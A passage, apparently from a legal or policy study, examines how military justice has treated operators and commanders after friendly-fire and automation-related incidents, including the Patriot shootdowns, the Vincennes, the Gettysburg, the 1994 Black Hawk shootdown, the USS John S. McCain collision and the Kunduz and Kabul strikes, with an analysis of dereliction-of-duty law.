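On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, who coordinated several batteries from a command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted the launchers prepared. But the batteries were in automatic mode and already had a target, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the missile's supposed position, it switched on its own seeker,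 found an F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier, and killed the pilot.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarised a different, official account from US Central Command, which ran the war. Central Command found that two batteries and the command centre had each mistaken the aircraft itself for a missile. Their matching reports made all three more confident, and the command centre then ordered two missiles launched.

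These accounts have different implications for blame. If the command centre ordered the launch, somebody deliberately decided to fire because of a false belief about the target. If Hawley is right, the director may not have intended to fire yet, and the mistake was about what the order would make the weapon do. An inquiry would then need to know whether the director had been taught the order's effect and how clearly the equipment displayed its mode.

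Central Command's version also shows how several people checking the same thing can make an error worse. Agreement between two batteries is good evidence only if they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. If the same interference had misled both, the second report would have added much less information than it seemed to. The students in Skitka's research did no better in pairs, and the soldiers at these three stations may have had even more reason to reassure one another.

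### Who answered for the Patriot shootdowns

The crew that shot down the Tornado was not punished. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported Central Command's finding that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent. The report attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF. This was only one of the British board's eight factors, and the one that placed the fault in British equipment.

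The finding of no negligence is easy to defend for the crew, because a reasonable person with the same training and the same minute to decide might well have fired. But the finding rests on a comparison of the crew's conduct with procedures that the British board considered defective, so it cannot clear the people who wrote those procedures, loaded the software or sent the battery to war without its communications equipment.

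Individual fault was more disputed in the F/A-18 case. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that investigators found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the published summary gave no details. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director, reasoning that there was enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile. Hawley thought this was unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias. In December 2004, a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. The pilot's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

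Commanders lost authority but faced no publicly reported penalty. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their permission to fire even in self-defence. The units launched no more missiles in the campaign. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to seek permission, so the restriction left Patriot largely unable to defend against them. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

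The published inquiries treated the system's design as something to repair. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's software, displays and operating rules were poorly suited to the war, and recommended giving operators more control. It also noted that IFF had performed badly in many training exercises and wondered why nobody had found the will to fix it. Neither the Board nor the British inquiry considered whether the manufacturer, Raytheon, should be liable. In *Blue On Blue*, a Texas television report, Riggs (2004) asked whether chronic problems with the system had contributed to the loss of the F/A-18.

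Hawley criticises the Army most strongly, for trusting the system naively, failing to prepare its crews to oversee it, and ignoring both the research and similar incidents in its own operational tests. The Army's conduct looks much more like negligence than that of the crew that shot down the Tornado, since the Army had years to consider the danger and the crew had a minute. After 2003 the Army made changes, including teaching crews to question the system's classifications. As of 2017, though, Hawley still considered training too short, and crews still made similar errors in tests when they met situations they had not practised.

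Hawley also doubts that more training would be enough. The general who asked for help after the shootdowns described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley argues that people are so bad at this kind of monitoring that it is unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably. An official requirement for "positive human control" had little effect on Patriot because nobody had clearly defined it, and officials could claim to meet it by having a person sit at the controls.

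### The Vincennes

The destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 is a strong argument against a rule that crews should trust their own judgment over the computer's, which the Patriot shootdowns might seem to support.

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas on a scheduled flight to Dubai. Iranian military aircraft used the same airport. Some of the cruiser's crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter, and the captain, Will Rogers, ordered two missiles fired at it. All 290 people on board died.

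The Vincennes had Aegis, a combat system that links a ship's radar, computers and weapons. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, compared the recordings from Aegis with what the crew remembered. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a civilian air route and sending a civilian IFF code. Crew members had told the captain that it was descending towards the ship.

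One operator had also reported a military IFF code. The most likely explanation is that the operator had left the IFF equipment pointing at the airport after the Airbus took off and had picked up a military aircraft there. So the crew had a reason for their first suspicion, though it came from misusing the equipment. Once they believed they were facing an F-14, they misread or misreported altitude figures that should have made them doubt it.

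Fogarty's inquiry concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role in this. It used the phrase "scenario fulfillment" to describe how crew members had fitted the evidence to the attack they expected. The ship was in its first battle, its guns were firing, and the airliner had not answered repeated radio warnings. Rogers had a little under four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

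The Vincennes crew seem to have believed that they were reporting what the system showed, so their error was not quite algorithm aversion. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. To see whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to compare successive readings on a smaller display. The information in the computer was correct, but the display design made it easy to misread under pressure.

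A crew member who unconsciously distorted the figures under stress was not aware of the risk, which makes recklessness hard to prove. This may not rule out negligence, since a navy trains its crews to read a display in battle.

The Navy court-martialled nobody. Officials judged Rogers by the information his crew had given him, not by what the computer had recorded. Superiors had proposed a letter of censure for the officer who coordinated the ship's air defences, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci dropped it. Rogers later received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration, for service that included command of the Vincennes.

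Relatives of some of the dead sued the United States and several companies that helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. American law bars suits over the armed forces' combat activities in wartime, and the court held that victims could not avoid this bar by suing the weapons' makers. It reasoned that soldiers in combat owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they direct force against, even when they have chosen the wrong target. On this reasoning, proving that a display was badly designed would not have been enough to win.

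Iran also brought a case against the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled it in 1996 as part of a deal in which the United States agreed to pay $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims. The United States admitted no legal liability, and no court had decided whether it had broken international law or whether anyone was at fault.

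The Patriot crew shot down the Tornado because they relied on the computer, whereas the Vincennes crew would not have shot down the airliner if they had relied on theirs. A prosecutor therefore cannot prove negligence simply by showing that an operator accepted or departed from a computer's label. The prosecutor would also have to show what reason the operator had to believe or doubt the label at the time, and whether the operator had a practicable way to check it. An operator who ignores a clear reading for no good reason may be as negligent as one who never looks at the video.

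### The Gettysburg

The US Navy took a harsher view of a captain's decision after a more recent shootdown. In December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, another cruiser with Aegis, was helping to defend the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Late at night its crew mistook two of the carrier's returning F/A-18s for anti-ship missiles and fired at them. Both aircrews survived. The two people in the first aircraft ejected just before a missile hit it, and a second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other aircraft.

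The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation a year later. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the most detailed account of the equipment. The ship's IFF had failed intermittently during the deployment, and so had Link 16, a network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The crew had reduced their radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and an early-warning aircraft overhead was having radar trouble.

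The people on watch aboard the Gettysburg did not know that the IFF was not working, because nobody had properly passed the information on. They labelled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly" and thought that all the friendly aircraft had landed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Like the Tornado, the jets looked more dangerous because a machine had failed to identify them as friendly. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators also criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too heavily on the ship's technology.

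The Gettysburg also had little practice working with the ships and aircraft around it. It had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, and it took no part in planning that night's air strikes, even though it was responsible for the group's air defence. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributed the misidentification to a lack of joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means that sailors speak up persistently when they think a colleague or superior is making a mistake.

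The investigators did not excuse the captain. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes their conclusion that the decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that action at several levels could have prevented it. Watch crews across the group had enough information and time to stop it. According to TWZ, the investigators considered the faulty equipment and the crew's poor skills, but held that the captain had been able to understand and compensate for both.

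That is close to a finding of negligence, though it is an internal investigation's opinion rather than a court's verdict. The investigators also found that the captain had lost track of the situation and that the crew had been unable to help. A captain in that state may not have been able to put much right, but the Navy appears to consider managing a ship's known weaknesses part of the captain's job, and to expect that work to begin well before an attack.

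The investigators also blamed people above the captain. They found that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the shot at the second aircraft, which was a lot to expect when the two launches came within about a minute of each other. The group's battle watch captain had less excuse for giving no cease-fire order for almost five minutes after the first report, despite a radio call of "Stop shooting at us." Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from the group's poor equipment and lack of practice. His admission, rare for a senior officer, places part of the fault in decisions made before the ship met any missile.

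The software also needed fixing. Navy officials told TWZ that the IFF problem affected other ships as well as cruisers, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in Aegis. As with Patriot, the published response to the system's defects was to pay for repairs.

What happened to the people involved is much less clear. In the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, a senior Navy official described penalties ranging from losing the qualification to stand watch to administrative procedures under military law, but declined to say who had received which. The Navy also redacted names and punishments from the investigation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the captain, the admiral or the junior sailors bore most of the consequences.

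Several news reports say the captain, Justin Hodges, was "relieved" in January 2025, which can sound like a dismissal but is also the ordinary naval term for handing over command. *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) reported that, according to the Navy, Hodges had finished a normal tour and left on schedule while the investigation was still under way. By contrast, the Navy openly dismissed the captain of the Harry S. Truman within about a week of the carrier's collision with a merchant ship that February, citing a loss of confidence.

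Keeping the penalties secret makes it hard for other crews to know what the Navy expects of someone whose equipment has failed, and that question still matters. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reported that an American F-16 was lost on 4 December 2026 because another US aircraft mistakenly targeted it, and that friendly fire had brought down three F-15s earlier in the war with Iran. Central Command is investigating the loss of the F-16 and has not yet explained why the other aircraft targeted it.

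## How military justice has treated failures to watch or verify

The Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns led to undisclosed penalties or none, yet American military law has an offence, dereliction of duty, that closely fits an inattentive supervisor. A prosecutor can prove it without showing that anyone meant harm, suspected a danger or committed a war crime.

### What dereliction of duty requires

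Dereliction of duty is an offence under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code for American service members. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Punitive Articles*, the part of the court-martial manual that explains each offence, lists three elements: the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it wilfully, through neglect, or through "culpable inefficiency", meaning inefficiency without a reasonable excuse.

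The duty can come from a treaty, a statute, an order, a standard operating procedure or the custom of the service. A requirement in the unit's procedures to check the video would be enough to establish the duty for the drone operator who failed to notice suitcases on a car.

For this charge, prosecutors must prove that the accused knew or should have known of the duty, but not that they knew of the danger. An operator who knew the rule about the video and ignored it therefore gains little by saying that they never suspected the label was wrong. This makes strong automation bias a much weaker answer to this charge than to one of recklessness. To show that the accused should have known of the duty, prosecutors can use regulations, training manuals, academic literature or the testimony of people who have held similar posts.

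Negligence in dereliction of duty means failing to take the care that a reasonably prudent person would have taken in similar circumstances. This is easier to prove than the "gross deviation" from reasonable care that the Model Penal Code requires. In 2018, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces confirmed in *United States v. Blanks* that negligence is enough to convict someone of dereliction, as it has been since the Uniform Code of Military Justice began.

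The manual makes an exception for ineptitude, giving the example of a recruit who tries earnestly at rifle training and still fails to qualify. An operator who watched attentively for six hours and then missed the suitcases might rely on this exception, but one who was looking at a phone could not.

The maximum penalties depend on the accused's state of mind and on whether anyone died or suffered grievous bodily harm.

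| Kind of dereliction | Without death or grievous harm | Resulting in death or grievous harm |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect or culpable inefficiency | 3 months' confinement and loss of two-thirds of pay for 3 months | 18 months' confinement, loss of all pay and a bad-conduct discharge |
| Wilful | 6 months' confinement, loss of all pay and a bad-conduct discharge | 2 years' confinement, loss of all pay and a dishonourable discharge |

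Negligent homicide is a separate offence under Article 134, with a maximum of three years' confinement. The prosecutor must prove that the accused's negligence caused an unlawful killing. Dereliction in its basic form requires no victim, so an operator who never looks at the video commits it even if every vehicle that day really is a military truck.

Most cases never reach a court. A commander can impose nonjudicial punishment, a penalty without a trial, under Article 15 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. Less severe administrative measures include counselling, admonition, reprimand and removal from a post. These can end a career, but they are not convictions and do not require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

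### The radar crew over Iraq

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives as part of Operation Provide Comfort, which protected Iraq's Kurds and kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel. The F-15 pilots thought they were attacking Iraqi Hind helicopters.

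An American AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System) radar plane was flying just over the border in Turkey. According to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, Congress's investigative agency, its crew had to warn friendly aircraft of threats, control them in the zone, and detect and identify every unknown aircraft. The crew did not operate the weapon. Their position resembled that of a supervisor on the loop, because the fighters could attack without their approval but would probably have held fire if told the helicopters were American.

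The radar plane's crew knew that the Black Hawks had entered the zone, because the helicopter pilots had reported it by radio. The F-15 pilots did not know, and when they twice told the crew that they had found unknown aircraft, nobody mentioned the Black Hawks.

People in at least six positions on the plane shared responsibility for preventing the accident. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, traces how each part of that responsibility lapsed.

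| Position | Job | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| En route controller | Control aircraft going to and from the zone | Kept control of the helicopters but thought they were still near the edge of the zone |
| No-fly-zone controller | Control aircraft inside the zone | Never took over the helicopters from the en route controller |
| Surveillance officer | Identify unknown aircraft | Belonged to a section that thought its job ended at the 36th parallel |
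| Senior director, Captain Jim Wang | Supervise the controllers | Did not respond to a query about the helicopters' missing symbol |
| Airborne command element | Represent the operation's commanders, with authority to stop an attack | Expected the pilots to ask for guidance first |
| Instructors | Help a new crew on its first flight | One took a break in the galley and another took a nap |

Some of these lapses followed from normal practice. Helicopters usually stayed close to the border, so crews had stopped handing them from one controller to the next. That day the Black Hawks were going much deeper into Iraq. Their pilots gave the destination by a code name, which the en route controller did not recognise and did not look up.

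The helicopters' radar and IFF signals then faded as they flew among mountains. The computer kept moving their track at its last known speed and direction, but without the H that marked a helicopter, so the display no longer carried that reminder of their presence. At one point the H appeared on the screen unattached to anything, and the surveillance officer put an arrow on Wang's display to ask about it. Wang did not respond, and the arrow disappeared automatically after 60 seconds.

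Wang later explained that the crew had assumed the helicopters had landed. Commanders on the ground were watching the same picture, and the crew did not want to show them a symbol in the wrong place. The concern was reasonable, but removing the doubtful symbol also removed the only sign that friendly aircraft might be nearby.

GAO reports that the plane's recordings again contained friendly IFF signals from the helicopters starting about seven minutes before the F-15s fired. The signals were intermittent for three minutes and then continuous for two. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screen to tell apart. The crew therefore had about five minutes to notice the signals, several times as long as the Patriot crew had in 2003. Nothing on the display alerted them, and they failed to notice, which psychologists would call an error of omission.

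### A duty that belonged to everyone

The general who led the Air Force's accident investigation wrote, in an opinion on the causes reprinted by GAO, that the controllers did not clearly understand their responsibilities towards the helicopters, and that radar crews did not routinely monitor Black Hawk flights or pass on information about them. The mission crew commander had flown only once in the previous three months and was not currently qualified. Leveson and colleagues add that the crew had completed one of two required simulator sessions, which used outdated maps and a list of friendly aircraft that did not include Black Hawks.

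An online encyclopaedia article, *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, quotes Wang's reply when investigators asked who was responsible for tracking the helicopters: "No one is responsible." If the quotation is accurate, it fairly describes how the crew worked, but not the rules. Air Force regulations required surveillance staff to track unknown aircraft throughout the zone, and the operation's orders made the radar plane's crew responsible for every aircraft in the zone.

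Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour who had been a victim of friendly fire, studied the case in the book *Friendly Fire*. He calls the gradual separation of everyday practice from written procedure "practical drift". His chapter on the radar crew also describes a "fallacy of social redundancy", the belief that adding people adds safety. Each person can relax because someone else is watching, as the pairs of students in Skitka's flight simulator may have done.

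Practical drift complicates a dereliction charge because, under the manual, custom can create a duty and be evidence of what someone should have known. A prosecutor can point to the regulation requiring the crew to track the helicopters. The defence can answer that no crew had done so for months, that instructors had watched crews skip it, and that a reasonable officer would have learned the job from them. The same problem would arise with a weapon whose written procedures require a check that experienced operators routinely skip.

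Commanders have sometimes treated this kind of confusion as a reason not to punish anyone. In 1943 American gunners fired on their own transport aircraft near Gela, in Sicily. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989) quotes General Matthew Ridgway's view that responsibility was "so divided, so difficult to fix" that nobody should be disciplined. Applied as a general rule, this reasoning would reward organisations for dividing duties badly.

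### The charges and the trial of Captain Wang

The Air Force did not follow Ridgway's reasoning at first. General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the investigation had found a "shocking number" of cases in which people failed to do their jobs (Los Angeles Times, 1994). Two commands investigated a total of 14 officers.

The officer who led the inquiry into the radar plane considered charging some of its crew with negligent homicide but decided against it. According to GAO, he reasoned that the pilots' misidentification of the helicopters was an independent, unforeseeable act that came between the crew's failures and the deaths, so a conviction would not stand.

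The radar plane was there partly to prevent pilots from mistaking one aircraft for another, so it is odd to call such a mistake unforeseeable. Unforeseeability would be an even weaker argument for someone supervising an autonomous weapon, whose job exists because the machine may choose the wrong target. A court would still need evidence that a warning from the supervisor would have come in time and prevented the deaths.

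The inquiry officer instead charged five officers with dereliction of duty: Wang, the two controllers, the mission crew commander and the airborne command element. A military judge heard 48 witnesses and recommended a court-martial only for Wang, with nonjudicial punishment for the en route controller. The Air Force dropped the other charges. The officers who avoided trial all received letters of reprimand.

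In the F-15 pilots' case, investigators charged only the wingman, with dereliction and negligent homicide. The lead pilot had asked him to confirm that the helicopters were Hinds, and the wingman replied "Tally two", which he later said meant only that he could see two helicopters. At a preliminary hearing, another military judge concluded that the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before this reply. On that view, the lead pilot had already relieved the wingman of the duty to identify the helicopters himself, so the wingman could not have been derelict in failing to do so. The Air Force dropped the charges.

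That left Captain Wang, 29, as the only person to stand trial. The Seattle Times' *Young Captain Is Left Holding the Baggage for Iraq Air Disaster* (1995) reported that he was accused of "gross inaction". The three counts were failing to warn the pilots that the helicopters were friendly, failing to supervise two crew members, and failing to maintain an accurate picture of the airspace. The maximum sentence was nine months' confinement and dismissal from the Air Force.

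The Los Angeles Times' *Radar Officer Acquitted in Downing of 2 Copters* (1995) reports each side's main arguments. Prosecutors used the plane's recordings to argue that the crew should have recognised the helicopters as friendly. They also cited a 1992 training evaluation, which recorded that Wang had once fallen asleep when he was supposed to be supporting fighter pilots. Wang testified that the screens showed only brown dots, which did not identify the aircraft, and that green dots would have let him tell friend from foe. His lawyer said the radar system had misidentified the helicopters. Wang also pointed out that the pilots had decided to fire without any input from his crew.

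The Christian Science Monitor's *Air Force Captain Free Of Friendly Fire Charges* describes a broader defence that the Air Force was making Wang a scapegoat for the failure of its whole air traffic control system. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fits part of this complaint, but Wang did have some control, since he could have answered the surveillance officer's query or asked his controllers where the helicopters had gone.

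On 20 June 1995 a jury of ten officers acquitted Wang on every count after less than five hours. Military juries do not explain their verdicts, so the acquittal does not settle how much attention the law requires from someone watching a screen. The jurors may have believed that the screens were misleading, that Wang's duties were too unclear, or that it was unfair to convict one captain for so many people's mistakes.

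### Sanctions after the acquittal

Many of the victims' relatives were furious. Kaye Mounsey, whose husband died in one of the helicopters, said that the government had promised accountability and delivered none. Defense Secretary William Perry replied that many officers had suffered serious damage to their careers. The Air Force's senior lawyer argued that such an incident did not mean everyone involved was criminally culpable.

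Some of that damage was less serious than Perry suggested. In August, General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, found that several of the reprimanded officers had since received promotions, awards or choice assignments, according to the Los Angeles Times. Their performance reports did not reflect what they had done. Fogleman put critical letters in the files of seven officers, barred the two pilots from flying duties for three years, and barred Wang and the two controllers from controlling aircraft for at least three years. He acted 16 months after the shootdown and within a week of a congressional hearing.

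Fogleman could sanction Wang without contradicting the jury, which had acquitted him because prosecutors had not proved a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Fogleman had to decide whether the Air Force should trust this officer with the same job again. An armed force can reasonably remove a supervisor who failed to notice something important even if nobody can prove negligence. The timing, though, makes it hard to tell how much Fogleman was responding to the officers' conduct and how much to Congress.

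Administrative penalties reached higher-ranking officers than the prosecution did. The task force's commander, a brigadier general, lost his command and received a letter of admonition, as did the general in charge of its air component. GAO criticised the accident report for repeating a false statement that the officer serving as airborne command element had no power to stop the attack, and for omitting the pilots' duty to report unidentified aircraft to that officer. GAO thought a fuller report might have influenced who received what punishment. It found no evidence that senior officials had improperly influenced the cases, but could not rule it out because the Pentagon refused to let it interview the officers who had made the decisions.

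### Naval captains and the USS John S. McCain

The US Navy has a stronger tradition of blaming the person in charge. *The Culture of Command* (Pyle, 2019) calls this the responsibility of command and distinguishes it from command responsibility in international law, which concerns subordinates' crimes. In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a merchant ship near Japan, and seven sailors died. The captain had gone to bed, and the officer on watch broke the Navy's rules by not calling him. The Navy court-martialled the captain anyway but later dropped the charges for reasons unrelated to their substance.

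Pyle, a Navy lawyer, argues that captains should be as responsible for machines' decisions as they are for their officers'. People are moody, distracted and sometimes disobedient, whereas a machine behaves as its programmers intended. It would therefore be strange to hold a captain responsible for an unpredictable officer but not for a predictable machine. This argument works for a conventional autopilot but much less well for the learning systems that concerned Matthias. A captain can also question, train and replace an officer, but may have no way to examine the machine's software.

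Even in the Navy, convictions have not been automatic. The Los Angeles Times' *Court-Martial Acquits Skipper of the Kinkaid* reported on a captain whose destroyer hit a merchant ship in 1989, killing the destroyer's navigator. He was the first Navy captain in more than a decade to be court-martialed for a collision. The judge acquitted him of dereliction because the prosecutor had not proved the case beyond reasonable doubt.

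The USS John S. McCain case ended differently. Early on 21 August 2017, two months after the Fitzgerald's collision, the destroyer was approaching Singapore through a busy shipping lane. The crew controlled its steering and speed with touch screens. The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, saw that the helmsman was struggling to do both jobs and ordered another sailor at the next console to take over speed control.

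While carrying out the order, the crew accidentally transferred the steering to the second console as well. When the wheel had no effect, the helmsman reported a loss of steering. The steering still worked, but nobody realised which console controlled it. When Sanchez ordered the ship to slow down, the second sailor slowed only one of its two propellers, because the touch screen was controlling them separately. This turned the ship further to the left, into the path of the tanker Alnic MC. The collision, about three minutes after the helmsman's report, killed ten sailors.

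The Navy at first charged Sanchez with negligent homicide, hazarding a vessel and dereliction of duty. In May 2018 he pleaded guilty only to dereliction. He received a letter of reprimand, forfeited $6,000 in pay and agreed to retire. Chief Petty Officer Jeffery Butler, who was responsible for training sailors on the steering system, also pleaded guilty to dereliction and lost one rank.

A year later the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent agency that investigates American transport accidents, published *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*. It gave the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the ship, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. It also found that the design of the touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely. The crew was using a backup manual mode,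 in which an operator at one console could take over the steering without the agreement of the operator who had it. Some of the sailors on the bridge were on temporary assignment from a cruiser with a different steering system.

The guilty pleas are consistent with these findings. A captain has a duty to put trained people at the controls before entering one of the world's busiest shipping lanes, and a badly designed console makes this more important. But a guilty plea by Butler, whose job was to teach the system, does not explain why the Navy had supplied a confusing system with so little training. A court-martial also could not have held the civilian engineers who designed the screens responsible, because military law applies mainly to members of the armed forces. The Navy later decided to replace the touch-screen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones.

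The pleas also established less about the law than contested trials would have. By pleading, Sanchez avoided the risk of a homicide conviction, and the Navy did not have to prove that his negligence, rather than the equipment or its own training system, had caused ten deaths.

### Kunduz and Kabul

Two mistaken American air strikes in Afghanistan show how commanders have handled failures to verify a target when people, not software, selected it.

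On 3 October 2015 an AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz and killed 42 people. The crew had orders to hit a nearby government building that the Taliban had occupied. According to the US military's investigation, the aircraft had moved away from its planned position to avoid a missile, so when the crew entered the building's coordinates, its sensors pointed at an empty field. The crew then looked for a large building that matched the verbal description and found the hospital.

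When the aircraft returned to its planned position, the same coordinates pointed correctly to the intended building, but the crew trusted the description instead. Like the crew of the Vincennes, they had correct information from a machine and did not act on it. About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had a list of protected sites that included the hospital, but did not notice the match.

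The Pentagon disciplined 16 people, including a general. The penalties included removal from command, suspension and letters of reprimand, but nobody faced a criminal trial. Investigators had found that some of those involved broke the rules of engagement and the law of war. General Joseph Votel of Central Command said the strike was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. MSF considered the penalties inadequate and called for an independent investigation.

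Votel's explanation does not account for why no one was charged with dereliction, because dereliction does not require intent. Someone at headquarters presumably had a duty to compare the coordinates with the list. American military law at the time gave commanders wide discretion over whether to prosecute, and here they chose discipline instead.

The Royal Australian Air Force's *Shoot, Don't Shoot* (2021), a book about avoiding catastrophic errors, has one dedication to the dead of Kunduz and another to the aircrew and the ground commander. It expresses the hope that nobody will ever be in their position again. This humane view treats the people who made the mistake as having been let down too, though a relative of one of the patients might reasonably want to know who let them down.

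On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. Operators had followed a white car for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing a bomb attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found errors in how the team had carried it out, poor communication, and confirmation bias (the tendency to interpret new information as support for existing beliefs). The video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, though he thought this was easy to miss in real time. He found no violation of law and no criminal negligence, and in December the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone.

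Said concluded that the team's belief was mistaken but not unreasonable. That may be fair to the individuals, who were expecting an attack days after a bomb at Kabul airport had killed 13 American service members, but it is less satisfactory as a judgment of the organisation. Said recommended assigning someone to challenge the team's assumptions before a strike, which suggests that the process had lacked a safeguard against a well-known error. Investigators who consider only whether each person acted reasonably within that process can overlook who should have designed a better one.

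### Iran's convictions over flight 752

Iran sent people to prison for a mistaken shootdown, but the result satisfied few of the bereaved. On 8 January 2020 an air-defence unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, which had just taken off from Tehran, and killed all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked American bases in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation, but it had not closed its airspace.

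Iran's official investigation blamed a chain of human errors. The unit had moved and had not realigned its radar properly, so its direction readings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport appeared to be approaching from a different direction. The operator could not reach a command centre and fired without the required approval. The case differs from Kabul and Kunduz because, on Iran's account, the unit knew that it had not received permission.

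In April 2023 an Iranian military court convicted ten people, sentencing the commander of the missile unit to 13 years in prison and the other nine to between one and three years. An association of victims' families rejected the proceedings as a sham that protected senior officials. Some relatives do not accept that the shootdown was a mistake. A Canadian government team found no evidence that it was premeditated, but held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible for leaving the airspace open and failing to manage an obvious danger. In July 2023 Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the International Court of Justice, arguing among other things that Iran had not conducted a fair and impartial prosecution.

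A prison sentence is therefore not a reliable measure of accountability. The Iranian court punished the unit's commander much more severely than the US Navy punished Sanchez, but it did not persuade the families that it had identified everyone responsible. They wanted to know who had kept airliners flying through an active air-defence zone, a decision made by people far senior to a missile crew.

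### The argument against punishing honest mistakes

The legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan argue in *Mistakes in War* that mistaken killings of civilians seldom lead to accountability. Khan had earlier obtained more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in the air war against the Islamic State. In a 2021 investigation for The New York Times, she reported that none recorded a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action.

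Some of those strikes were probably careful decisions based on misleading information, and the assessments were not criminal investigations. Even so, it is hard to believe that more than a thousand reviews included no case of carelessness. The reviews never found fault, perhaps because the reviewers were not looking for it, and without such a finding a dereliction charge is unlikely.

Armed forces have a serious argument for restraint in prosecuting mistakes. People who fear prison may hide their mistakes, and then nobody can correct the causes. The Air Force accepts this argument in its safety investigations. It promises witnesses confidentiality because, as GAO notes, much of the information is available only from the people involved. After the Black Hawk shootdown, however, the Secretary of Defense replaced a safety investigation with one that would be more open to the public and could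 supply evidence for prosecutions.

That choice seems to have made it harder to learn from the shootdown, because witnesses had the most reason to withhold the details that were most useful for preventing another accident. Leveson and colleagues found that the F-15 pilots' explanations changed significantly between the day of the shootdown and their official testimony about a week later. They also write that the threat of court-martial made it impossible to establish why the radar crew disagreed about who was tracking what.

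Officers also worry that fear of punishment would make crews hesitate when hesitation is dangerous. This argument is most persuasive in a case like the Tornado's, but it is weak in the Black Hawk case. The helicopters were slow, posed no threat to the fighters, and were flying away from the area the fighters were protecting. According to GAO, officials in the operation saw no need for haste and had designed their rules to slow such encounters down.

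Discipline and prosecution remain possible despite both concerns. An armed force can keep what witnesses tell safety investigators out of court and still use recordings, logs and orders as evidence. Military prosecutors faced a similar restriction with the lead F-15 pilot. They could not use against him the testimony he gave at his wingman's hearing, but they could still charge him on other evidence. Relying on other evidence should be easier with a computerised weapon than it was in 1994, if the system records what the operator saw and did.

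The argument is also stronger for honest mistakes than for neglect. An armed force needs to hear about it when a pilot studies a blurred image and misreads it. If an officer skips a required check because nobody ever performs it, a penalty might discourage that neglect, but punishing only that officer would leave everyone else's habits unchanged.

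## Drivers who were supervising automated cars: the Uber and Tesla cases

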